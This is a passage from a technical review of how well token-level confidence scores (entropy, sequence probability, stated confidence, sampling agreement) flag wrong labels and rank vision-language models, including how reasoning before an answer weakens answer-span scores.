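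In Welch and colleagues' results for all four models, sequence probability had a higher Spearman correlation than mean token entropy for every model on OK-VQA and MathVista. Entropy had the higher correlation for every model on MMMU-Pro-Vision and for three of the four on pet breeds. The largest gap was for InternVL3-9B on OK-VQA, where the correlations were 0.557 for sequence probability and 0.447 for entropy, which convert to AUROCs of about 0.82 and 0.76.

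Most of that gap seems to come from answer length. Perplexity, which corrects for length, had a correlation of 0.474 in this case, close to that of entropy. On the two benchmarks with free-form answers, longer answers were apparently wrong more often, which favours sequence probability. That measure would have no such advantage in a labelling job where some class names have more tokens than others. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, where nearly every answer was a single token, length had no effect and entropy's correlation was only 0.005 to 0.029 higher.

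A labelling system for sports images supports the same conclusion. *Native Association* (2026) describes a model that detects players and reads their shirt numbers. Each field of its output has a separate confidence, calculated as the geometric mean of the field's token probabilities. Using the arithmetic mean or the lowest probability instead made no material difference, as one would expect when a shirt number is one or two tokens long.

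Structured output can inflate token probabilities. To guarantee a valid format, the same system's software blocks every token that the format forbids at each position. The remaining tokens then share all the probability, so a token can score close to 1 merely because few others were allowed. The system therefore runs the finished answer through the model again with nothing blocked, and uses the probabilities from that run. This adds about 150 milliseconds, or 10% of the time it takes to generate the answer.

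For short labels, it makes sense to use whichever score is available and easy to explain. When the full distribution is available, computing both scores takes little extra computation, and comparing them on a few hundred checked labels may show whether one is clearly worse for the model in use.

### Whether several answers beat one

Uncertainty can also be measured by sampling several answers instead of reading the token probabilities of one. This helped in tests by Hoche and colleagues, where kernel language entropy beat mean token entropy by 0.014 to 0.063 but took more than five times as long to run. Semantic entropy looks weaker in the averages partly because it did little better than chance for one model, Qwen3.5-2B, with an AUROC of 0.529 on OK-VQA. For the other six models on that dataset, semantic entropy averaged 0.687, against 0.623 for mean token entropy.

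Welch and colleagues found the opposite. They measured agreement as the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. When the models answered without reasoning, mean token entropy had a higher rejection ratio than agreement in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, often by a wide margin. For Qwen3-VL-32B on pet breeds, the ratio was 0.683 for entropy and 0.382 for agreement.

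Part of the reason is that agreement produces many ties. If a model names the same breed ten times out of ten for most photos, agreement can't rank those photos, but token probabilities still differ between them. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with deliberately misleading images. A model that mistakes a bag for a pouch may write "pouch" every time, so its sampled answers show no uncertainty. Among the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly in the paper's tests, semantic entropy was high where the model's internal representation of the image was uncertain and low where it was not.

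Sampling has a much larger advantage over token scores when answers are long. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on 12 models, and one of its benchmarks, LLaVA-Bench, calls for long open-ended replies. On that benchmark, methods that compare the meaning of several replies had their largest lead over token scores, and mean token entropy scored as low as 0.49 for one model, which is no better than guessing. Many tokens in a paragraph are uncertain only in their wording, so this result is weak evidence about class names. It is a good reason to ask for a label instead of a description when a label is enough.

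### Token scores against stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is needs no access to probabilities, which is attractive with commercial interfaces, but it has usually worked less well than token confidence. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions with five open models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They measured token confidence as the probability of the chosen option's letter or number, divided by the total for all the options. For stated confidence, they asked the model to give a probability for each option. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the seven models on three general benchmarks.

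| Benchmark | Token confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.46 to 0.78 |
| MMStar | 0.61 to 0.74 | 0.44 to 0.64 |
| ConBench | 0.70 to 0.91 | 0.36 to 0.78 |

Token confidence was better for every model on all three. The comparison slightly disadvantages stated confidence, because Dang and colleagues entered 50 out of 100 whenever a model failed to state its confidence, but that can hardly explain such large gaps.

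The order reversed on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. For MiniCPM-V-2.6, InternVL2.5-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, token confidence had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.57, and stated confidence between 0.58 and 0.78. An AUROC of 0.32 means wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones. Difficulty alone probably isn't the cause, since Welch and colleagues got 0.70 to 0.75 with three of their four models on the vision-only version of the same benchmark.

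Another odd result is more likely to be a technical fault. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, GPT-4o's token confidence scored only 0.53, while the open models scored 0.85 to 0.88. Dang and colleagues also report precision-recall figures, which imply an accuracy of about 21% for GPT-4o and 76% to 82% for the open models. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and GPT-4o is better at reading diagrams than that. A mismatch between its answers and the numbering of the options would produce both the low accuracy and the useless confidence scores.

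Dang and colleagues then trained a small logistic model to combine the two kinds of confidence. For the five open models on the three general benchmarks, the combination brought the scores closer to actual accuracy in all 15 cases. It helped much less with ranking, where its AUROC was higher than that of the better original score in eight cases and lower in seven. For a review queue, adding stated confidence to a working token score may not be worth the trouble.

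A variation that takes less computation is to show the model its own answer, ask it to confirm the answer with yes or no, and use the probability of "yes". This is also a token score, although it comes from a second question. When models answered without reasoning, Welch and colleagues found that the mean token entropy of the answer had a higher Spearman correlation than the yes-or-no score in 12 of 16 combinations. In one exception relevant to labelling, Qwen3-VL-32B on pet breeds, the yes-or-no score reached 0.457 and entropy 0.392.

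Stated confidence is not always the weaker signal, as Sinhal and colleagues found with Gemma-3 on colon tissue. When it fails, this usually seems to be because it hardly ever varies, as with MedGemma.

### Small models and damaged photographs

Ferdous (2026) tested mean token probability in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*. Two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, were shown 100 photos of dishes from the Food101 dataset and asked to choose the right name from four. They then saw the same photos with six kinds of damage (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting and loss of resolution), each at three strengths. With the undamaged photos, this makes 19 conditions per model.

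Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt's example reply, which contained the number 85, may have encouraged this. SmolVLM gave a usable number in only one of 15 attempts with three prompts. By contrast, Qwen2-VL's mean token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 on the undamaged photos. Ferdous gives its overall range as 0.92 to 0.99.

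These figures rest on very few errors. Qwen2-VL got 99 of the 100 undamaged photos right, so its AUROC of 0.92 means only that about eight right answers had a lower token probability than the wrong one. The reported 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97 is far too narrow, because bootstrapping resamples the same error and can't show how a different error would have scored. The quoted range also omits glare, where the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.91, and severe low light.

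Conditions with more errors give a fairer test. Apart from severe low light, Qwen2-VL gave between five and 13 wrong answers in each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Wrong answers | Mean token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium glare | 7 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Strong compression | 5 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
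| Medium loss of resolution | 5 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The token probability does better than stated confidence in all seven rows, so its advantage is probably real for this model. But the rows are not independent, because they use the same 100 photos and a difficult dish may cause errors in several rows. The task was also easy, because Ferdous drew the three wrong options at random from the other 100 dishes and few would have resembled the right one. Real labelling jobs often involve similar classes.

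SmolVLM's results are closer to those of the larger studies. In the three conditions with 11 to 26 errors, its mean token probability scored 0.67 to 0.77. Many of its other intervals are wide enough to include 0.5, and Ferdous calls those results inconclusive.

Severe low light was the only condition in which both models made many errors. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and SmolVLM's fell from 97% to 42%. The mean token probability had an AUROC of 0.62 for Qwen2-VL and 0.54 for SmolVLM, and neither was clearly above chance. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence did no worse, with an AUROC of 0.68.

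An AUROC near 0.5 is a less serious problem here than scores that stay high when accuracy falls. If a model is guessing, no score could tell its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones. But Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 77 percentage points while its mean token probability fell by less than six, so a cut-off chosen on normal photos would accept many wrong labels. Rescaling does not help. When Ferdous fitted a temperature to Qwen2-VL's stated confidence on undamaged photos, its calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on those photos but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. A simple brightness check before labelling would catch such dark photos without relying on the model.

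## Whether a more confident model is a more accurate one

The AUROCs so far compare labels from a single model, so they don't show which of several models mislabels least. A score can be good at finding one model's errors and still be useless for comparing models. Average confidence can be computed without checked labels, so it would be a convenient way to choose a model for a labelling job if the most confident model were also the most accurate.

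Suppose models A and B each label the same 100 photos.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of right labels | 60 | 90 |
| Score of every right label | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Score of every wrong label | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average score | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Within each model, every right label scores higher than every wrong one, so both models have an AUROC of 1. Yet A has the higher average score, even though it makes four times as many errors as B. Merging all 200 labels into one queue would lower the AUROC to 0.52, because A's wrong labels score higher than B's right ones.

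A model's average confidence can also match its accuracy when its scores don't help find wrong labels. If model A were 60% accurate and scored every label 0.60, and model B were 90% accurate and scored every label 0.90, each average would match the model's accuracy exactly, but wrong and correct labels from the same model would have the same score.

### Four models on underwater litter

Yousaf and colleagues studied whether VLMs could help underwater robots find litter. They tested InstructBLIP, DeepSeek-VL2, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 7,212 images from the TrashCan dataset and 8,610 from SeaClear. Each model listed the contents of each image under four headings, and a fixed rule turned the list into classes (animal, vegetation, object and trash). An image can belong to several classes. Objects appear in most of the images and vegetation in only 5% to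 7%.

An answer can therefore be partly right, so the study measures performance with the F1 score and the Jaccard index instead of plain accuracy. The Jaccard index is the number of correctly named classes divided by the number of classes that are named or present. If a picture contains an object and trash, and the model names an object and an animal, the index is 1/3. F1 counts the correct class twice in both the numerator and the denominator, which gives 2/4. The figures below are averages across the two datasets.

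| Model | F1 | Jaccard | Mean top-token probability | Mean token entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

LLaVA was the most confident model and the least accurate. InstructBLIP had the highest entropy and the best F1. Yousaf and colleagues conclude that a more confident model does not necessarily perform better, and advise choosing a model by its performance and calibration.

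They also write that token-level uncertainty correlates with performance and can point to mislabelled predictions, but their results don't show this. They computed the scores for every image, but their analysis of uncertainty and performance compares only the four models' averages and includes no correlation or AUROC across images. Models with higher average entropy tended to have higher F1 (a rank correlation of 0.8), the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty signalled errors. Within each model, low scores may still have picked out the badly labelled images.

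The breakdown by class comes closest to a comparison within one model. DeepSeek's entropy rose steadily as its F1 fell, from 0.81 for objects (F1 of 0.86) to 0.94 for vegetation (F1 of 0.14). InstructBLIP's pattern was similar but less regular. But LLaVA had lower entropy for animals (0.46) than for objects (0.61), although its F1 was 0.20 for animals and 0.66 for objects. Qwen had its highest entropy for objects, the class it handled best. The expected pattern therefore appeared only in the two better models. Differences between classes are also weak evidence about single images.

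### Calibration and accuracy

The models rank in the same order by ECE as by F1, but this supports the advice about calibration less than it seems to, because most of the agreement follows from how ECE is calculated. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the gaps that make up its ECE all have the same sign, so the ECE equals the model's average confidence minus its average performance.

That is very nearly what happened here. For LLaVA, 0.88 − 0.29 is 0.59, and the reported ECE is 0.58. The same subtraction gives 0.26 for InstructBLIP, 0.28 for DeepSeek and 0.47 for Qwen, all within 0.01 of the reported values. It also works for each model on each dataset separately. (The study's formula for ECE uses F1, but the numbers fit the Jaccard index, which is also how the results are labelled.)

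Three of the four average confidences lie within 0.01 of each other, while the Jaccard index ranges from 0.29 to 0.51. The ECEs therefore differ mostly because the Jaccard indices do, with a higher index giving a lower ECE. If every model had reported a confidence of 0.80 for every image, the confidences would have carried no information, but the ECEs would have been 0.29, 0.31, 0.49 and 0.51, in the same order, and would have led to the same conclusion.

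Choosing a model by its ECE also saves no work, because computing ECE requires checked labels, and those labels can be used to compare the models' accuracy directly.

### How the answer format affects the comparison

LLaVA's overconfidence is not an artefact of the ECE, but the answer format may have added to it. Each score averages over all the tokens a model wrote, up to 80, including the category headings that the prompt required. These heading tokens make the score less sensitive to a model's doubt about the label. They distort comparisons between models even more, because headings make up a larger share of the answer when a model lists fewer things.

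Suppose two models each use 12 tokens for headings and punctuation, with a probability of 0.99 per token. The first model adds four tokens about what it sees, each with a probability of 0.60, and averages 0.89. The second adds eight such tokens and averages 0.83. The first looks more confident, but it may have missed half of what is in the picture. Omissions lower the F1 score, but a crab that the model leaves out has no token, and so no low probability to reveal the omission.

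The study's figures partly fit this explanation. On TrashCan, LLaVA's mean top-token probability was 0.84 for objects and for trash but 0.89 overall, so something other than naming objects and trash raised the average. InstructBLIP showed no such difference. The explanation is incomplete, though, because LLaVA's 0.84 is still higher than the other three models' 0.75 to 0.79 for the same classes.

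### Rankings of many models

Studies with more models have found that the more confident ones are usually more accurate. In *Ranked from Within*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to rank 32 open models from more than ten series without any checked answers. They ran the models on nine sets of questions about images. For each model and question set, they averaged an uncertainty score over all the answers, then compared the models' ranking by this average with their ranking by accuracy.

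The table gives the Spearman correlations. The signs are left out, so a high value means that the score ordered the models well.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Mean negative log-probability | Mean token entropy | First token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| AI2D | Multiple choice | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| RealWorldQA | Multiple choice | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
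| MMMU | Multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| GQA | Free text | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ChartQA | Free text | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| OCRVQA | Free text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| TextVQA | Free text | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| DocVQA | Free text | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Average | | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last column uses the negative log-probability of the first token. Ranking the models by their accuracy on the other benchmarks did worse, with an average correlation of 0.60. On this evidence, a model's confidence on a user's own images may be a better guide to its accuracy on them than its published results on other benchmarks.

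These correlations can't be compared with the much lower 0.26 to 0.43 that Welch and colleagues' entropy scores reached with Qwen3-VL-8B. Here each point is a model, with its score averaged over a whole benchmark, which removes most of the noise in single answers. A correlation of 0.9 across models doesn't show how well the score would sort one model's labels.

Answer format was a problem here too. Some models answered a multiple-choice question with only the letter, while others added the option's text, as in "B. Columbia". The extra words are easy to predict once the letter is there, so the models that wrote them looked more confident and moved up the ranking. Tu and colleagues suggest using only the probability of the option letter.

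The researchers also attribute the weaker results of entropy to differences in vocabulary size. LLaVA-1.5 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and PaliGemma one of 257,000. To make the models comparable, they divided each entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is the highest value entropy can take. This correction may itself distort the comparison. Two models that each split their probability equally between two labels both have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but dividing gives 0.067 for the smaller vocabulary and 0.056 for the larger one.

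The ranking became unreliable when the models were nearly equally accurate. Tu and colleagues also compared 15 variants of LLaVA of the same size but trained differently. The mean negative log-probability correlated with accuracy at 0.98 on both TextVQA and ChartQA, but at only 0.26 on AI2D and 0.28 on MMMU. The variants' accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points on TextVQA but by only four on AI2D. AI2D has about 3,000 questions, so each measured accuracy is uncertain by almost two points, and the true order of the variants is partly unknown.

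### Conformal sets and what they measure

Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, report a correlation of about −0.75 between accuracy and a different measure of uncertainty, the size of a conformal set. They tested 18 models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and told them to reply with only the option letter, which avoids the problem of extra words.

A conformal set is a shortlist of options that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. The study builds these sets in three ways.

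1. Split the checked questions into two halves.
2. In the first half, look up the probability that the model gave to the right option of each question. Find the cut-off that 90% of these probabilities reach.
3. In the second half, put every option that reaches the cut-off into the shortlist, and average the lengths of the lists.

Short lists, which are meant to show that the model is certain, also depend on its accuracy, because the cut-off is set from the probabilities the model gives to the right answers. Suppose a model always gives 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the other three, so its confidence never changes. If it is right 95% of the time, the cut-off is 0.97 and every list has one option. If it is right only 60% of the time, the right option often has a probability of 0.01, so the cut-off drops to 0.01 and every list contains all four options.

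Azad and colleagues also report each model's mean entropy over the options, which can be calculated without knowing the right answers. Their tables give accuracy, set size and entropy for 16 of the models, averaged over the six datasets. The rank correlation with accuracy, calculated from these averages, is −0.93 for set size but only −0.61 for entropy. The weaker correlation is the relevant one for anyone without checked labels.

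The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, provide no token probabilities, so the researchers asked them to state a likelihood for each option. When they tested this substitute on GPT-4o-mini, its rank correlation with the real token probabilities averaged 0.41 over five datasets and was only 0.06 on MMMU-Pro. The results they list for Claude are also identical on all six datasets, which looks like a copying error. Because of these problems, the useful evidence comes from the 16 models that do provide token probabilities.

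### Why a few models can give the opposite answer

A correlation of −0.61 allows many exceptions. These four models from the study by Azad and colleagues rank in exactly the reverse of the order that the correlation predicts.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 51.1% | 0.93 |
| Pixtral 12B | 48.5% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 44.4% | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.9% | 0.18 |

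Someone who tested only these four models would have concluded, as in the underwater study, that the most certain model is the least accurate. Even if entropy were unrelated to accuracy, ranking four models by certainty would give the exact reverse of their accuracy ranking one time in 24.

The exceptions come mostly from comparing different families of models. Within the five open families that appear in more than one size, the more accurate model had the lower entropy in eight of nine pairs. The same was true of 77 of the other 111 pairs, or 69%. All three Gemma models had an entropy below 0.21 and both Qwen models had one above 0.78, although the larger Qwen was more accurate than any of the Gemmas. A model's general level of confidence seems to depend as much on how its company trained it as on how accurate it is. Part of the difference may be technical, because the researchers ran some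 models themselves and used others through an API, and APIs often return only the most probable tokens.

Ranking models by confidence doesn't always match their ranking by accuracy, even within the same family, as the LLaVA variants show. Comparing models within a family probably helped here because they differed greatly in size, and so in accuracy.

Three of the researchers behind the underwater study later worked on one that found the opposite. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) had Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision classify 34,912 video frames from moving robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen classified the frames best overall and had the most reliable confidence and calibration. The models assigned probabilities to three classes instead of writing a list under headings, which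 should make their scores easier to compare. But with only three models, the most accurate one has a one-in-three chance of also ranking first on an unrelated measure.

The underwater study differs from the larger ones in that it tests few models, all from different families, and its scores cover long answers made up partly of headings. Free text alone doesn't explain the result, because in Tu and colleagues' tests the mean negative log-probability ranked the models better on free-text questions than on multiple choice (0.83 against 0.69 on average). The free-text answers there were presumably short, though, and a model could rarely get one wrong by leaving out part of a list.

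### One model on different sets of images

Average confidence may be more useful for comparing datasets than for comparing models. In Azad and colleagues' tables, each model tended to have lower entropy on the datasets where it was more accurate. Across the six datasets, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was between −0.83 and −1 for all 16 models. Some of this correlation comes from the number of answer options, since having up to ten, as in MMMU-Pro, raises the entropy and makes guessing harder.

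A rise in one model's average entropy from one batch of images to the next is therefore a reason to check more of its labels. The rise doesn't show how far accuracy has fallen, because a model's confidence can barely change while its accuracy drops sharply, as happened with Ferdous's very dark photos.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) separates estimating one model's accuracy on new data from ranking several models on the same data. A measure called the nuclear norm did well at both. It is the sum of the singular values of a table of class probabilities, which has one row per image and one column per class. The singular values describe how much the rows vary in each independent direction. The sum is high when the predictions are confident and also spread over the classes.

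For four images and two classes, the nuclear norm is 2.83 if the model assigns two images to each class with certainty. It is 2.00 if the model assigns all four to the same class with certainty, and 1.41 if it gives both classes 0.5 every time. Average confidence is the same in the first two cases. The difference matters for a model like MedGemma, which confidently overused the label "smooth muscle". But the nuclear norm would also be low if most of the images really belonged to one class. It also requires a probability for every class, and to get those from a generative model, one has to score all the candidate labels.

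### Checking a small sample instead

Tu and colleagues also ranked the models by their accuracy on just 50 labelled questions and compared this ranking with one based on the negative log-probability of the least likely token in each answer.

| Benchmark | 50 labelled questions | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| MMMU | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| TextVQA | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| ChartQA | 0.98 | 0.93 |

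Each method did better twice, so a model's confidence was about as useful here as 50 checked answers. That makes it useful for narrowing down a long list of models. For the final choice between two or three, a labelled sample is safer, and testing the score requires one anyway. If two models differ in accuracy by five points, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the images, a sample of 200 gives a 95% interval of about ±5 points for the difference. That sample could barely separate the two models, but it would clearly show a gap of 20 points.

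## When the model reasons before it answers

Most of the token scores above come from models that named a label straight away. Many newer VLMs write out their reasoning first, either because they are prompted to or because they were trained to. This can make the answer more accurate, but the reasoning usually settles the label before the model writes it, so the label's token probability is high whether the label is right or wrong.

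### Where the doubt goes

Suppose a model gives "crab" a probability of 0.52 and "lobster" 0.40 when it answers directly. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model might write "The shell is broad and flat, so this is a crab" and then give "crab" a probability of 0.99. On another run it might write that the antennae are long, so the animal is a lobster, and give "lobster" 0.99. The model's uncertainty about the animal is unchanged, but neither label's score reflects it.

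The overall chance that the model gives a label is

P(label) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(label | reasoning)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning texts the model could write. The label's token probability in one response is only the last factor, for the one text the model happened to write. The doubt has moved to the other factor. A single response doesn't reveal it directly, because the probability of a reasoning text also reflects many choices of wording that have nothing to do with the animal.

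Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. To observe it, they cut off Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning on MathVista problems at successive points and measured the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. This probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

Rankings get worse when nearly all the scores end up close to 1 and the small remaining differences depend on something other than correctness, such as how often the reasoning names the answer. An equal rise in scores would not spoil a ranking by itself. Answers that the reasoning named more often tended to have higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the high scores.

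The effect is extreme when a model answers repeatedly in one conversation. On 200 MathVista problems, Welch and colleagues told the model to reason further and answer again while its earlier answers stayed in the context. From the second answer on, the probability of the model's answer was close to 1. If a model checks its label in the same conversation, the new label's score is therefore nearly useless for spotting wrong labels.

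### Scores with and without reasoning

The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of mean token entropy over the answer span. The first two result columns use Qwen3-VL-8B with different prompts. The third uses Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason.

| Benchmark | PRR, direct answer | PRR, prompted reasoning | PRR, trained to reason | Accuracy in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
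| Pet breeds | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.086 | 79.3%, 76.2%, 77.2% |
| OK-VQA | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.065 | 55.9%, 52.1%, 56.0% |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.403 | 38.1%, 46.0%, 56.6% |
| MathVista | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 | 63.6%, 70.4%, 80.3% |

On pet breeds, the corresponding AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.54 with prompted reasoning and to 0.51 with the reasoning-trained model, which is close to guessing. On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model was much more accurate, but its wrong answers tended to have slightly lower entropy than its right ones.

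The exception is MMMU-Pro-Vision, where entropy lost only a modest part of its value. The questions are hard, so the reasoning may often have ended without making one answer clear. Sequence probability held up less well with prompted reasoning, dropping from 0.450 to 0.123, although the answers were single tokens. Rounding may be part of the reason, because a probability extremely close to 1 can round to exactly 1 and produce ties, while entropy still reflects the tiny probabilities of the other tokens.

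Prompted reasoning lowered the PRR of mean token entropy in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark that Welch and colleagues tested, and worsened the calibration of sequence probability in 13 of them. Results from the reasoning-trained model are weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the model's extra training may have changed its probabilities in other ways.

A gain in accuracy doesn't always make up for the loss in ranking. With prompted reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on pet breeds rose from 82.2% to 86.4%, but the PRR of its entropy fell from 0.683 to 0.016. AUGRC, where lower is better, rose from 0.046 to 0.076. Reviewing the reasoned labels in random order would have given 0.068. A review queue based on entropy would have missed more errors with the reasoned labels, even though they were more accurate.

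The yes-or-no score, which comes from asking the model to confirm its own answer, degraded less. With prompted reasoning, it had a higher PRR than entropy in 14 of the 16 combinations. For Qwen3-VL-8B on pet breeds, its PRR still dropped from 0.709 to 0.314.

### Hiding the answer in the reasoning

If naming the answer in the reasoning inflates the answer's probability, removing those mentions should partly reverse the effect. Welch and colleagues tested this on about 3,900 OK-VQA responses from Qwen3-VL-8B in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer. They replaced each exact mention with a mask marker and had the model recompute the probability of the same final answer, so accuracy couldn't change.

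Masking any part of a text might affect the score, so they also masked an equal number of randomly chosen reasoning tokens as a control. They repeated both tests on MathVista. The table gives the PRR of sequence probability.

| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning left intact | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer masked in the reasoning | 0.475 | 0.200 |
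| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the reasoning recovered about 94% of the loss, while random masking recovered a fifth. This is good evidence that explicit mentions of the answer cause most of the problem on short factual questions. Recovery was less complete for mean token entropy, which rose from 0.071 to 0.329, compared with 0.481 without reasoning.

On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Random masking made the ranking worse than leaving the reasoning intact, so hiding tokens evidently hurts the ranking there, whichever tokens are hidden. A chain of calculations can also determine a number without stating it, so if the last visible step is "6 divided by 2", hiding the "3" that follows changes little. Exact matching may also remove the same digit where it means something else.

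Masking could be used to score labels as well as in experiments, since it takes only one extra pass through the model. But it requires access to the model's probabilities for text the user supplies, and exact matching would miss synonyms and descriptions, such as "a crustacean with a broad shell and ten legs" for a crab.

### Averaging over the whole response

Another option is to look for doubt in the reasoning itself. Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, compared token entropy averaged over the whole response with token entropy averaged over only the text after the reasoning. They tested Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and GLM-4.6V-Flash on 300 questions each from MathVista, MMMU-Pro and HallusionBench, whose questions cover illusions, charts and deliberately altered images.

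The table gives the AUROC of whole-response entropy, and the average answer-span entropy in bits. If answer-span entropy worked as intended, every value in the last column would be higher than the one to its left.

| Model | Benchmark | AUROC, whole response | Answer-span entropy, right answers | Answer-span entropy, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | HallusionBench | 0.85 | 0.137 | 0.249 |
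| Qwen 2B | MathVista | 0.67 | 0.263 | 0.278 |
| Qwen 2B | MMMU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.441 |
| Qwen 8B | HallusionBench | 0.76 | 0.395 | 0.389 |
| Qwen 8B | MathVista | 0.64 | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| Qwen 8B | MMMU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.321 | 0.419 |
| GLM | HallusionBench | 0.76 | 0.096 | 0.055 |
| GLM | MathVista | 0.73 | 0.113 | 0.101 |
| GLM | MMMU-Pro | 0.71 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

Whole-response entropy was higher for wrong answers in all nine cases, and every difference was statistically significant. Answer-span entropy was clearly higher for wrong answers in only three cases. For GLM on HallusionBench it was clearly lower, so a queue that sent high-entropy answers to review first would have done worse than random order. (The paper describes lower entropy for wrong answers as "conventional", which reverses the usual expectation. The averages show the actual direction.)

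These figures include only responses that ended normally. The 2B model ran out of its 8,192 tokens on 125 of the 300 MMMU-Pro questions, often while repeating itself. The software reports when the model hits the limit, so finding these responses doesn't require an entropy score.

*Don't Blink* averages over the whole response, while Welch and colleagues scored only the answer, which is why the two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning ruins token scores. Raghu and Pandev also found answer-span entropy unreliable after reasoning. The whole-response average almost entirely reflects the reasoning. When Welch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MathVista, for example, it wrote an average of 1,373 reasoning tokens and 1.4 answer tokens, so the answer would make up about 0.1% of a whole-response average.

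The reasoning and the answer also need separate cut-offs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that a score based on log-probabilities was 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning before it.

### The same responses scored both ways

In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) measured the entropy of the reasoning and of the answer in the same responses. The main test used 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a photo contains a certain object. Among the "yes" answers, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.899 for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning and 0.492 for the reasoning-trained version. The entropy of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.647.

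The drop from 0.899 may overstate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning-trained model answered neither "yes" nor "no" to 22% of the questions, and Singal left these out of the comparison. They were probably among the most doubtful cases, so excluding them leaves fewer errors that are easy to detect with any score. Only 34 of the remaining "yes" answers were wrong, so the figures are also imprecise.

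A review queue has to rank all the answers, not just the "yes" answers. The table gives the AUROC for finding errors of either kind with the reasoning-trained model.

| Score | POPE | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Reasoning entropy | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Number of reasoning tokens | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Both scores from the reasoning beat answer entropy on both benchmarks. In a smaller test on open questions from VQAv2, another set of questions about images, reasoning entropy scored 0.680 and answer entropy 0.595. The gap was widest for answers other than yes, no or a number (0.733 versus 0.467), but that group had only 97 answers.

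At least one reasoning model keeps the signal in its answers. Answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.716 on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's "yes" answers, and reasoning entropy had 0.759. There were only 35 errors, so that difference could easily be due to chance. A model's training seems to matter, so anyone using a new reasoning model should test the answer score before discarding it.

InternVL3-8B wrote reasoning for only half of the POPE questions. When it skipped the reasoning, 13.1% of its "yes" answers were wrong, compared with 6.0% when it reasoned. For a model like this, token uncertainty can't be averaged over the reasoning for half of the labels, and labels with and without reasoning need separate rankings.

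### Entropy or just length

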